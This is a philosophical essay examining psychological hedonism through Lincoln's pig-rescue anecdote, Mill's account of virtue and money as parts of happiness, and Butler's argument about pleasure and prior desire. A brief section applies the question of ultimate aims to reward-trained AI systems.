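# Can one goal explain everything an agent does? Psychological hedonism, Mill's parts of happiness, and the goals of trained AI systems

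## The claim that one goal lies behind every action

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people have one ultimate goal in everything they do, which is to gain pleasure or avoid pain for themselves. It belongs to a wider family of views that trace every action to self-interest. Most philosophers reject these views, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes, but parts of psychology and economics have long assumed something like them.

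A story about Abraham Lincoln shows how a defender of such a theory can explain an apparent counterexample. Lincoln was travelling by mud-coach and telling a fellow passenger that selfishness prompts all men, even when they do good. The passenger disagreed. As they crossed a bridge over a slough, they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets had got into the mud and were in danger of drowning. Lincoln called to the driver to stop, ran back, and lifted the piglets onto the bank. His companion asked where selfishness came into that. Lincoln replied that it was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying.

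The American philosopher Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, tells the story in full and warns that it may be apocryphal. He took it from F. C. Sharp's 1928 book *Ethics*, which quotes an Illinois newspaper, the Springfield Monitor. A New Zealand paper, the Te Aroha News, had printed the story in February 1898 as *Lincoln's "Enlightened Self-Interest"*, also crediting the Monitor. This reprint identifies the passenger as E. D. Baker, later a general, who died in the Civil War. By 1898 Lincoln had been dead for more than thirty years, so neither man could confirm or deny the story. A contributor to the online discussion *An "out-of-character" moment for Lincoln?* (2014) quotes at length a different version, from J. B. McClure's collection of Lincoln anecdotes. In this version, Lincoln is alone and wearing new clothes, and there is only one pig. He rides past, keeps thinking about the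 pig, and turns back after two miles. He first attributes the rescue to pure benevolence, then decides that he did it to "take a pain out of his mind".

In this story, which may not be true, Lincoln wanted the piglets out of the mud, but he explains that want as a way to get peace of mind. Since he wanted peace of mind for himself, the rescue appears to fit the theory. The same explanation can be given for almost any act of kindness, because people who help usually feel better for it, or would have felt worse if they hadn't helped. On this account, someone who returns a lost wallet does it to avoid guilt, and someone who risks her life in a burning building does it to feel like a hero, or because she fears what people would say if she stayed outside.

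### Two ways of wanting something

The reply relies on a distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires. A desire is ultimate if one wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if one wants it because one believes it leads to something else one wants. Philosophers use "desire" broadly here, for any state of mind that moves a person to act, including much of what we ordinarily call a motive or a reason.

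A purely instrumental desire lasts only as long as the belief that supports it. A patient wants the dentist's drill because he believes it will end his toothache, and if the tooth stopped hurting and needed no repair, he would no longer want the drill. Lincoln's account of himself therefore has the rather odd implication that a drink erasing his memory of the sow and her litter would have served him as well as the rescue did.

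Psychological hedonism is the claim that people's only ultimate desires are for their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. Feinberg quotes a careful statement of it by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, on which the ultimate desires are to get or prolong pleasant experiences, and to avoid or cut short unpleasant ones, for oneself. If a mother ultimately wanted her child to enjoy life, psychological hedonism would be false, because the pleasure she wanted would be the child's. According to the theory, she can want her child's enjoyment only as a means to her own.

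The best-known statement of the view opens Jeremy Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham writes that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which govern us in all we do, say and think. He answers objectors much as Lincoln did, by saying that any effort to throw off the two masters will only "demonstrate and confirm" our subjection to them. On his view, a man who renounces their rule in words still remains under it. Bentham offers little argument for this, and he breaks off a few lines later with the remark that this is enough of "metaphor and declamation".

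Psychological egoism is the broader claim that people's only ultimate desires are for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) lists several accounts of what that good might be: pleasure, the satisfaction of one's desires about oneself, or the possession of things such as knowledge or virtue that are good for a person whether or not she desires them. Hedonism is the kind of egoism that takes this good to be pleasure. A man who ultimately wants power, and would want it even if it made him miserable, could fit egoism on some accounts of his good, but he could not fit hedonism. So an argument against egoism in general also refutes hedonism if it succeeds, while an argument against hedonism may not apply to other kinds of egoism.

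Both theories allow that people care about others, but only as a means to their own good. They also allow for mistakes and weakness of will, since a man who eats too much and regrets it may still have been aiming at his own good. An egoistic desire also doesn't have to be selfish in the everyday sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody.

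Whether a desire is egoistic or altruistic depends on how the person thinks of whoever would benefit. Suppose John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him as an end in itself. John does not realise that he is looking into a mirror. He would be helping himself, but the egoist has to count his desire as altruistic because he wants to help someone he takes to be another man.

### Why people have believed it

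The claim is appealing partly because one motive is simpler than dozens. In 1751 David Hume complained that a "love of simplicity" had led philosophers into much false reasoning. Simplicity can be a reason to choose between two theories that explain the facts equally well, but it cannot show that they do.

Another argument for the theory starts from the truism that all my actions come from my own desires. It wrongly concludes that, because I am pursuing my own ends when I act, I am always after something for myself. Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, recognized the mistake in 1726, and Feinberg explains that whose desire it is and what the desire is for are separate matters. Lincoln's wish to save the piglets was his own, but it could have been a wish for their safety or for his own comfort. To get from "all my motives are mine" to "all my motives are selfish", the egoist needs a fact about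 what people aim at, which a tautology cannot supply.

The argument from self-deception is better. People do hide their motives from themselves, and often call something duty when they want applause, so perhaps they are always wrong about their motives. Feinberg finds no fallacy in this argument, but he thinks it has too little evidence, because showing that self-deception is common does not show that it is universal. Self-deception also weakens the obvious reply, which is that people sincerely report other motives. A farmer may be sincere when he says that he loves his children with no thought of himself, but psychologists have found that people are bad at reporting many of their own mental states, so his sincerity does not settle what his ultimate desires are.

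Egoists also argue that children have to be taught kindness through rewards and punishments, so people are only ever kind to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. The premise is doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Warneken and Tomasello (2007) in which children as young as fourteen months spontaneously helped a person they seemed to think was in need, which is early for them to have learned that helping is rewarded. This does not prove that the children were altruistic, because they might have been born expecting some benefit. But even a child who did learn kindness through rewards may now want to be kind for its own sake, because how someone acquired a desire does not show what the desire is for.

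### What would refute it, and what would follow

According to psychological hedonism, everyone's only ultimate desires are for their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Feinberg adds that its defenders mean this as a law of human nature, under which people are incapable of ultimately wanting anything else. The theory is therefore false if even one person has once ultimately wanted something else, however many other actions it explains correctly. Its opponents can grant that people pursue pleasure for its own sake much of the time, and need only deny that they always do.

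A single exception would refute the claim, but the exception has to be an ultimate desire, which nobody can observe directly. We can see a man lift pigs out of a slough, but not what he ultimately wants. This difficulty is why the dispute has lasted so long, and why some critics suspect that the theory's defenders would let nothing count against it.

A defender can also weaken the claim. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a position he called predominant egoism, on which people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when family, friends or a favourite cause will benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this empirically plausible. Because the position allows exceptions, it is compatible with a soldier throwing himself on a grenade, but it no longer explains every action by one goal.

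Refuting psychological hedonism would not show that people are sometimes altruistic, meaning that they ultimately desire the good of someone else, because some desires are for nobody's good. Malice is the clearest case. A man who ruins himself to injure an enemy may want the injury for its own sake, with no thought for his own interests. Feinberg thinks people have sacrificed themselves to harm others about as often as to help them, and Butler regretted that men were not more selfish than they are. A hedonist can answer that the avenger is after the pleasure of revenge, just as Lincoln was after peace of mind. But if that answer fails, the avenger's ultimate desire is still to harm someone, so his case is not evidence of altruism.

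The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a stranger case from Bernard Williams, in which a madman has an ultimate desire that a chimpanzees' tea party take place in the cathedral. He does not want it for the fun of watching, and he might even provide in his will for it to happen after his death. Nor does he want it for the sake of anyone's welfare, whether his own or the chimpanzees'. If such a desire is possible, a person can have ultimate desires that are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Egoism and altruism cannot both be true, but both could be false of such a person, even though much of the literature treats them as if one had to be right.

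### What people want and what is worth wanting

Psychological hedonism is a descriptive claim about what people in fact desire, so its truth depends on the facts of human motivation. The claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself is an ethical one, and so is ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever most advances her own interests. One can accept the descriptive claim and reject the ethical ones. A stern moralist, for example, might agree that everyone pursues pleasure and deplore it. One can also hold that pleasure is the only good and complain that people sacrifice it for fame or revenge.

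Bentham makes a descriptive claim and an ethical claim in a single sentence when he writes that pain and pleasure both "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". The descriptive claim is about each person's own pleasure, while the ethical claim, his principle of utility, judges an action by its effect on the happiness of whoever's interest is in question. When that is the community, its interest is the sum of its members' interests. A person who can ultimately want only his own pleasure will serve the general happiness only when it suits him. This is presumably one reason Bentham gives the law so large a part in his system, since the law can attach pains and pleasures to conduct and so give a selfish man a reason to promote the general happiness.

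Some argue that if people can be moved only by their own interest, a morality that asks for anything else asks for the impossible, so only egoistic duties remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the premise, psychological egoism, seems to be false. It also doubts that a moral judgment must be able to move everyone who makes it, since we do not always withdraw our judgment of a man when we learn that nothing could have moved him to act better. John Stuart Mill, who inherited Bentham's ethics, also relied on the claim that one goal lies behind every action. He answered the counterexamples by counting virtue and money as parts of happiness once people desire them for themselves.

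### Utility, reward and trained systems

Economists also describe an agent by a single quantity. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, a function that gives tea the highest number and water the lowest describes her ranking. The word "utility" comes from Bentham, who used it to mean the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or prevent pain. A modern utility function records what an agent prefers, but not why. A function that gives rescued piglets a higher number than drowned ones describes Lincoln equally well whether he cares about the pigs or only about having a quiet afternoon.

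A reward function is a rule that scores what a system does. In a video game, it might give a point for every coin collected. For a program that answers questions, it might give a high score to answers that people rate well. The designers choose this rule and apply it from outside the system, whereas a utility function describes the agent's own preferences.

A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Programmers can write one by hand, such as a thermostat's rule to turn on the heating below eighteen degrees. A system can also learn its policy, which is then usually stored in a very large set of adjustable numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them. In training by reward, the system tries something, the reward function scores it, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system's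 policy tends to score well, but the system need not be aiming at a high score.

When people say that a trained system wants something, they face the same problem as Lincoln's companion on the coach. The same behaviour can fit several different aims, and the aim they name may be only a means to another. Because training favours whatever scores well, people can say "it wants reward" about anything the system does, as easily as they can say "he wanted peace of mind" about any kind act.

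## Mill's reply: virtue and money as parts of happiness

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill agrees with his opponents that some people want virtue for its own sake. He still holds that people desire nothing but happiness, because for these people virtue has become a part of their happiness. Lincoln explained his rescue of the piglets by a further desire, for peace of mind. Mill does not explain virtue in this way, as a means to a clear conscience or a good name. Mill's argument can be called the "compound-happiness reply", though the phrase is not his.

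### What the argument was meant to prove

Mill wanted to establish that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. That would make it the standard of right conduct. He did not think that anyone could deduce a claim about ultimate ends from something more basic, so he looked for evidence instead. His argument in chapter 4 runs roughly as follows:

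1. The only evidence that something is desirable as an end is that people desire it as an end.
2. Each person desires his own happiness as an end, so happiness is one of the things desirable as ends.
3. Some people also desire virtue, money, power or fame for its own sake.
4. Someone who desires one of these things for its own sake desires it as a part of his happiness.
5. People therefore desire nothing as an end except happiness, including its parts.
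6. Happiness is therefore the only thing desirable as an end.

Mill also has to connect each person's happiness to the happiness of all. He argues that since each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all people taken together.

The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked the first step in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had compared "desirable" with "visible", since the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring, and people have bad desires as well as good ones. Feldblyum, in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, replies that Mill offers desire only as fallible evidence that further reflection can overturn. Feldblyum imagines someone who thinks Justin Bieber is a mediocre singer and then realises that the opinion comes entirely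 from jealousy. Bieber may still be mediocre, but this person has lost his reason for thinking so. On Feldblyum's account, reflection can discredit a desire in the same way, and Mill counts only the desires that survive it as evidence of what is worth wanting.

I find this a fair defence of the first step, but it leaves the psychological claim where it was.

Even if desire is good evidence of what is desirable, Mill must also show that people desire only happiness before he can conclude that only happiness is desirable. Utilitarians can reject this psychological claim. Henry Sidgwick largely agreed with Mill's ethics but wanted to separate it from this theory of motivation. In *Pleasure and Desire* (1872), he tries to prove that the psychological claim is "in no important sense true".

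### How a means becomes an end

Mill starts with music and health, where the claim is easiest to accept. When someone enjoys a concert, the enjoyment is part of the happiness he wants, so he doesn't want the music as a means to something further. In the same way, a day at the beach is part of a good holiday, while packing the suitcase is only a means to one.

Mill says that there is nothing originally more desirable about money than about "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people first want it only as a means to the things it will buy. But they think of money and those things together so often that money itself becomes attractive. This is the association of ideas, a mechanism that Mill and his father, James Mill, used to explain much of mental life. It can eventually produce a miser, whose desire to have money is stronger than his desire to spend it.

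The miser is good evidence that a desire can change in this way. Mill observes that the miser's love of money keeps growing while his desires for the things it could buy weaken. If he still wanted money only as a means, he should be losing interest in it. Power and fame are slightly different, since Mill thinks they bring some immediate pleasure from the start, but he believes most of their attraction also comes from helping us get other things we want.

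Mill thinks people come to love virtue in the same way they come to love money. At first, their only motive to be virtuous is that it brings pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. Sturgeon, in *Mill's Hedonism* (2010), takes these pleasures and pains to include social rewards and punishments, such as the praise and scolding that children receive. Over time, some people come to love virtue for itself, through the same blind process that makes a miser love money. Sturgeon points out that Mill gives no reason to think one change is more rational than the other. Mill prefers people who love virtue because they benefit those around them, while people who love money, power or fame often do harm.

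Mill concludes that people desire nothing except happiness. If they want something as a means, they want it ultimately for the sake of happiness, and if they want it for itself, it has already become part of their happiness.

### Acting from habit

Mill expects the objection that a person of settled virtue carries out his purposes without thinking of the pleasure in them, and persists even when that pleasure has faded or the pain of going on outweighs it. He admits this, but answers that such a person is acting from will, which is different from desire. Will begins as an offshoot of desire, but habit can make it independent, so that people go on doing what they no longer want to do. Someone with a bad habit may even keep it up against his considered preference.

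Suppose a nurse has visited the same bad-tempered patient every morning for twenty years. She stopped enjoying the visits long ago, and she would feel no guilt if she handed him over to a colleague. An opponent of hedonism might cite her as someone who ultimately wants the patient's good. Mill can reply that she goes out of habit, so her visits are no evidence about what people desire.

This reply removes many of the most promising counterexamples, because people who keep to a purpose through hardship are the ones who seem least concerned with pleasure. But it conflicts with Mill's claim that happiness is the sole end of human action. If the nurse acts without aiming at pleasure, then only her earlier desires had that end, and her walk this morning does not. John Skorupski's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a passage from the *System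 of Logic* in which Mill concedes that a motive is not always the anticipation of a pleasure or a pain, because settled purposes also cause our actions. So Mill traces every desire to one goal but, unlike Bentham, does not trace every action to it.

Mill's account of the nurse could still be false. He holds that a will to do right can begin only if the person comes to think of virtue as pleasant or of its absence as painful. If the nurse formed her purpose without ever thinking of virtue this way, she would be a counterexample. A critic would have to know her history to show this, because watching her walk to the patient could not settle it. A defender of Mill would have to say in advance how to tell habit from desire. Otherwise he could attribute an action to desire whenever the person seemed to enjoy it and to habit whenever she did not.

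Two of Mill's own claims are also hard to reconcile. He writes that when a purpose is habitual, "we often desire it only because we will it". Yet he holds that we can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant we find the idea of it. Both can be true only if forming the habit makes the thing pleasant to think about, and Mill does not say that it always does.

### A question of fact or of words

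Mill calls it a "question of fact and experience" whether the only things people desire for their own sake are those they find pleasant or find it painful to lack. He thinks we can answer it only by practised observation of ourselves, helped by observing others. But he predicts that this evidence will show desiring a thing and finding it pleasant to be "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". He adds that it is a "physical and metaphysical impossibility" for people to desire something out of proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it.

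Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, found these statements hard to reconcile. If desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same fact, then anyone who denies Mill's claim contradicts himself, and self-observation cannot test it. Sidgwick traced the problem to an ambiguity in the word "pleasure". When we say that a man does "as he pleases", we usually mean only that he acts by choice, even if he chooses to sit through a long and miserable funeral. The claim that people desire what is pleasant is a tautology if "pleasant" means whatever attracts the will. If it means a certain kind of feeling, the claim is open to debate, and Sidgwick thought it false.

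One could answer Sidgwick that people sometimes learn from experience that two names refer to one thing, as astronomers learned that the morning star is the evening star. Feldblyum reports that many scholars read Mill this way, as claiming an identity he discovered by observation. But astronomers could find each star in the sky before they knew the two were the same. For Mill's discovery to be like theirs, we would need some way to tell that a person finds a thing pleasant besides noticing that he wants it.

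Some philosophers today define a pleasant thing as one we want more of for its own sake. Feldblyum cites these theories to show that the identity claim is a respectable position. It may well be, but this definition does not help Mill answer his question of fact. It makes it true by definition that what we want for its own sake is pleasant, so no experiment or introspection could count against that claim.

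Feldblyum also describes a second interpretation, on which people desire a thing for its own sake because they think of it as pleasant. This would be a psychological law, and it could be false. Mill supports some such view in a note he wrote in 1869 for a new edition of his father's book on the human mind, where he says that desiring a thing and thinking of it as pleasant are inseparable but not identical. If Mill held this view, the bold language of *Utilitarianism* overstates his position, and he can consistently ask readers to look for a desire without the pleasant thought. Feldblyum does not choose between the two interpretations, since the paper's aim is to show that either can support the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good.

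### What the argument rules out

The phrase "part of happiness" can also be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, a thing is part of someone's happiness only if having it pleases her or lacking it pains her. On the wide reading, anything she desires for itself is part of her happiness simply because she desires it.

Suppose a woman has promised a dying friend that she will burn his letters, and she wants to keep the promise for its own sake. She gets no pleasure from the thought of having kept it and no pain from the thought of breaking it. She isn't acting from habit, because she has never done anything like it before. On the narrow reading, Mill has to say that no such woman could exist. He says almost exactly this about virtue when he writes that a man would not desire it if having it gave him no pleasure and lacking it no pain, except for its other benefits to himself or to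 people he cared for. If such a woman exists, the narrow claim is false, but a critic would have to show that she has no hidden feelings about the letters.

On the wide reading, she is not a counterexample, because keeping the promise became part of her happiness when she came to want it for itself. The same is true of Williams's madman and his chimpanzees' tea party. It is also true of a penitent who wants to suffer, with no hope of reward and no satisfaction in his suffering, since his misery would be part of his happiness. No ultimate desire could be a counterexample, because the claim that people ultimately desire only happiness would mean that they ultimately desire whatever they ultimately desire.

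The argument would also fail as a defence of hedonism on the wide reading. If virtue is part of happiness just because someone wants it, happiness is no longer pleasure and the absence of pain, and Mill has no basis to conclude that only pleasure and the absence of pain are desirable as ends.

Mill gives the wide reading some support when he calls happiness "a concrete whole" and says that people desire its ingredients in and for themselves. Sturgeon sets out this reading but rejects it, showing that Mill keeps explaining the parts of happiness in terms of pleasure, sometimes within a few lines. Mill writes that life would be short of "sources of happiness" if things that once left us indifferent did not become "sources of pleasure". He also says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because being conscious of having it is a pleasure, or being conscious of lacking it is a pain,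 or both. These passages are hard to explain if Mill had given up hedonism, so the narrow reading is better.

Sturgeon cites two philosophers who dispute the hedonist reading of Mill. David Brink argues that Mill is not a hedonist, and Terence Irwin thinks that Mill moves back and forth between hedonism and another conception of happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* also says that Mill rejected the psychological egoism of Bentham and his followers.

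Sturgeon thinks Mill means that people desire virtue or money *for* the immediate pleasure of having it, as opposed to the pleasure of what it will bring. This version of the narrow reading is stronger than the claim that pleasure or pain always accompanies an ultimate desire. The woman with the letters would be a counterexample to both claims. But if she took some pleasure in keeping her promise, she might be a counterexample only to Sturgeon's version, because she could enjoy having kept it without having kept it for the enjoyment.

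A footnote in Mill's essay on the philosopher William Whewell supports Sturgeon's interpretation. It also covers a case that chapter 4 leaves out, the desire for someone else's happiness, which is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that people desire only their own. Mill writes that we come to want other people's good unselfishly once "we have learnt to find pleasure in it", and that it is then part of the happiness we seek. On this view, a father who wants his daughter to recover wants it for the immediate pleasure of seeing her well, not because she will look after him in old age.

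### Whether money can be part of a feeling

Moore took the talk of parts literally. If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, he asked, does Mill think that a miser's actual coins are in the miser's mind, as part of his pleasant feelings? He thought one might as well say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral. He charged Mill with contradicting himself by first saying that money is desirable only as a means to happiness, then admitting that people desire it for itself. Mill hides the contradiction, Moore argued, by treating a means to an end as the same thing as a part of it, and this destroys the distinction between means and ends on which hedonism depends.

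Moore is unfair to Mill in two ways. As Sturgeon says, the miser presumably wants to be in the state of possessing the coins. He does not want them to be in his mind. And Mill says only that something people once wanted as a means to happiness can later become part of it, which does not make being a means the same as being a part.

But possessing money is not a feeling either, so Moore's question still needs an answer, and the comparison with music does not provide one. Hearing a string quartet is an experience, and an enjoyable experience could be part of a happy life in a fairly plain sense. A man can own a fortune, however, while asleep or without knowing about it. If he enjoys the thought of owning it, the pleasure is in the thought, and the money seems to be only one of its causes.

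Sidgwick, whom Sturgeon quotes, took a milder view. He called the talk of parts "a mere looseness of phraseology", forgivable in a popular book. He thought Mill wanted to distinguish people who value money only for what it buys from people like the miser, who enjoy the mere consciousness of having it. Sturgeon accepts this account of what Mill meant. He mentions more recent critics who draw a harsher conclusion from it. Irwin, for example, says that virtue and money are, strictly speaking, just further means to pleasure.

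These critics seem to be right about the strict point. If the miser wants his gold only for the pleasure of knowing that he has it, then the gold is a means to that pleasure, and an empty vault would serve him as well as a full one, as long as he never found out. If he would insist on a full vault even when it brought him some worry, then he wants something besides the pleasure.

Sturgeon nevertheless thinks that Mill found a real difference among motives. Someone who helps a neighbour to get a favour back is different from someone who helps because he takes immediate pleasure in seeing his neighbour do well. The second person's pleasure is benevolent, and Sturgeon does not find it very misleading to call his desire benevolent too. He argues that even if every desire turned out to be for one's own pleasure, we would still call the concern of people like this unselfish. Sturgeon defends Mill's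 theory as consistent but rejects it, because he believes that people also desire the good of others without aiming at any pleasure of their own.

Skorupski offers what may be the best defence. On his interpretation, a generous person who gives a present takes pleasure in the prospect of giving, not in the prospect of getting pleasure. He wants to give for its own sake because he thinks of giving as enjoyable, and this desire does not derive from a desire for pleasure. This makes sense of Mill's insistence that giving is part of the man's happiness and not a means to it. It also leaves a claim that could be false, namely that nobody can want something for its own sake without thinking of it as enjoyable. The woman with the letters would still be a counterexample if she took no pleasure in the prospect of burning them.

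On this defence, Mill is no longer a psychological hedonist. The giver has an ultimate desire for something other than his own pleasure, even though he would not have that desire if giving bored him. Skorupski accepts this, and says that Mill saw his rejection of psychological egoism as one of his differences from Bentham. But by Mill's own rule of evidence, if people desire giving for its own sake, they have the same kind of evidence that giving is desirable for its own sake as they have for pleasure. Mill would need a further argument to show that only the enjoyment is desirable for its own sake.

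### Where a desire came from and what it is for

Mill's account of association does not show that people now want virtue for the pleasure it brings, even if that was the only reason they first cared about it. Similarly, a man who learned French to impress a girl may no longer be trying to impress her when he reads a French novel.

Sidgwick describes a man who finds his life dull and takes up some scientific or socially useful work to keep himself occupied. The work bores him at first, but after a while he becomes eager to achieve its purpose, even though he began it for his own benefit. Sidgwick says the same of kindness. We might cultivate a kindly disposition because we have heard that kind people are happy. If we succeed, we will want to do good to others "for their sake and not for our own", even though our original motive was purely egoistic.

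Sidgwick also doubted that all our impulses were at first directed towards pleasure or away from pain, since he could find no evidence for it. As far as anyone can observe, children want things other than their own pleasure just as adults do, and perhaps more so, since they act more from instinct and reflect less. But he did not think his case depended on this. Even if everyone once desired only pleasure, adults now desire other things too, including virtue, and their desire for virtue sometimes conflicts with their desire for pleasure.

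This objection defeats any argument from association alone. Mill does not quite argue that way, because he also claims that people who love virtue find pleasure in it now. He uses the history of association to explain how they came to enjoy something that once left them indifferent. To refute him, a critic has to deny either that they take this pleasure or that the pleasure is what they want.

Still, association doesn't show that money and virtue become parts of happiness, as Mill needs it to. It explains how someone could come to desire them for themselves, but his opponents already believe people do that. It doesn't guarantee that the pleasure will transfer along with the desire or last as long. Psychologists can test whether a desire fades soon after its rewards stop, and if it does, it was probably still instrumental. But a desire that survives without its old rewards may be sustained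 by a new pleasure or by none at all, and association is compatible with both.

Moore adds that a present pleasure can cause a desire without being its object. When he thinks of drinking a glass of port, he says, the idea gives him pleasure, and this pleasure helps make him want the port. He already has that pleasure, so it cannot be what he desires. Moore borrows a phrase from the philosopher F. H. Bradley to distinguish "a pleasant thought" from "the thought of a pleasure". Mill's formula, that we desire things in proportion to how pleasant the idea of them is, seems to be about pleasant thoughts. If so, it could be true of everyone even if no one ultimately desired pleasure.

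Moore has another, weaker argument. He says that pleasure cannot be the only thing he desires when he wants port, because a desire for pleasure alone might lead him to drink wormwood. But a hedonist can reply that Moore desires port as a means to pleasure, and that his belief that it will taste better than wormwood is enough to make him choose it.

A hedonist who accepts the distinction between a cause and an object can still say that people aim at pleasure unconsciously. On this view, the miser thinks he wants gold and the lover of virtue thinks she wants to do right, but both are pursuing pleasure without knowing it. Sidgwick conceded that this would be hard to disprove, since some pleasure normally accompanies achieving any aim, but he thought it equally hard to prove. Once we stop relying on what people are conscious of wanting, he wrote, there seems to be no clear way to tell which of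 an action's consequences was its end.

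## Whether pleasure in an outcome shows that pleasure was the aim

People are pleased when they get almost anything they want. A gardener who wants her roses to bloom is pleased when they do, and a man who wants his brother to recover is glad when he does. From this the hedonist infers that people really want the pleasure, and that the roses and the recovery are only ways of getting it.

Feinberg points out that getting what we want doesn't always bring pleasure. A lawyer may work for twenty years to become a judge and feel little on his first day in the job. This does little to refute hedonism, which is a theory about what people aim at, not what they get. The hedonist may even take the judge's disappointment as a sign that he wanted pleasure, since he did get the post.

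Even if pleasure followed every success, it might only be a by-product. Feinberg borrows the psychologist William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

The liner example shows that the inference is invalid, but not that people want anything besides pleasure. It also makes hedonism seem less plausible than it is. Shipowners have no wish to burn coal, whereas almost everyone agrees that people sometimes want pleasure for its own sake. So when people get pleasure from succeeding, it is reasonable to suspect that pleasure was their aim. To answer this, a critic of hedonism has to explain why pleasure would follow success even if nobody was aiming at it.

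### Butler's food and stone

Butler offers an explanation of this kind in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, where he describes two kinds of desire. Self-love is a general desire for one's own happiness, and a person acting from it wants other things only as means to that happiness. The other kind is desire for particular things, such as food, honour, revenge or a neighbour's good. Butler thought that people act from both.

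Joseph Butler argued that we get pleasure from particular things because we already want them. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, he thought, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a runner who comes second. She will be happy if she wanted to finish in the top three and disappointed if she cared only about winning. The result is the same in both cases, so the difference in pleasure must come from what she wanted.

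As an argument against hedonism, this runs:

1. People get pleasure from some external things only because they already wanted those things.
2. If the pleasure depends on an earlier desire, that desire was for the thing itself and not for the pleasure.
3. People therefore sometimes desire external things themselves.
4. Psychological hedonism is therefore false.

"External" here covers anything other than one's own pleasure, so even a nap counts. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reads Butler this way and also adds the word "some" to the first premise. Butler's own wording suggests that all pleasure in external things depends on an earlier desire, which is too strong. A cool breeze or a sunset can please someone who wasn't hoping for one. In the 2011 version of the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Joshua May adds the taste of sugar, which seems pleasant whatever we want. But the argument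 needs only some pleasures to depend on desire, as the runner's does.

### Sober and Wilson's reply

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson objected in 1998 that Butler's conclusion does not follow even if he is right about where pleasure comes from. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Butler's evidence supports at most this sequence of causes:

Desire for food → eating → pleasure

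The hedonist can accept it and add an earlier cause:

Ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

In both sequences, the person wants food and is pleased because she gets what she wanted. The hedonist adds only that she wants the food as a means to pleasure. Hedonists have always agreed that people desire food, roses and other people's recovery, so they can accept step 3 of Butler's argument. To reach step 4, Butler would need to show that some of these desires are ultimate.

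Tilley notes that a hedonist can explain a desire that has to exist before the pleasure does, because only the expectation of pleasure needs to come first. A diner can order the pudding because he expects to enjoy it, even though he has not enjoyed it yet.

The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He claimed that the expectation also has to come after the desire. If I do not want to do someone a kindness, doing it will not gratify me, so I have no gratification to look forward to until I have the desire. Tilley replies that people can expect to enjoy something before they want it, because someone they trust recommends it or it resembles things they have enjoyed. A chess player who has never thought about playing go might hear the rules, expect to like it, and only then want to play.

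Tilley also considers a weaker version of Kames's claim, on which people can expect the pleasure beforehand but have no strong evidence for it until they have the desire. This version fails too, because long experience of similar things can be strong evidence. If the chess player has enjoyed every similar board game he has tried, he has good reason to expect that he will enjoy go.

Someone defending Butler could instead strengthen the first premise to say that the pleasure depends on an earlier *ultimate* desire for the thing. If that were true, hedonism would be false. But the hedonist denies that people have such desires, so the argument would assume what it was supposed to prove.

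Feinberg thinks that kindness supports the stronger premise, because someone who cared nothing for the animals he rescued, as Lincoln claimed of himself, could hardly get peace of mind from rescuing them. This is a good challenge, but a hedonist can answer it. An animal's cries might distress a man directly, as a car alarm distresses people who have no concern for the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another egoistic explanation, that someone may enjoy helping because being the one who helps satisfies his desire for power. These explanations need not be true of most people who help, but they show that we cannot infer an ultimate concern for others from the pleasure of helping them.

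### What Butler's argument does refute

Butler's argument defeats the inference from pleasure to aim, including the looser version that the liner example did not refute. Suppose that fulfilling a desire tends to please people, whatever the desire is for. Then a gardener who wants roses for their own sake will be pleased when they bloom, and so will a gardener who wants roses only for the pleasure. Since the pleasure would look the same in both cases, it gives us no reason to think that every gardener wants roses only for the pleasure. Tilley likewise concludes that Butler's premise, if true, blocks a tempting inference to hedonism, even when people do not offer the inference as a strict proof.

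Some commentators think that Butler was attacking a cruder theory, on which even the immediate object of every desire is pleasure. A defender of this theory would say that a man who seems to want a new watch really wants the pleasure of owning one. Butler's argument contradicts this if "a desire for food" just means a desire to have food. Tilley answers that a committed defender would deny that anyone has such a desire, and so would reject the first premise. The argument might still persuade someone who is undecided, because most people think that they sometimes want the watch itself.

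Psychological hedonism in its usual form, which holds that people want everything else for the sake of pleasure, may therefore still be true. But the fact that success pleases people is not evidence for it.

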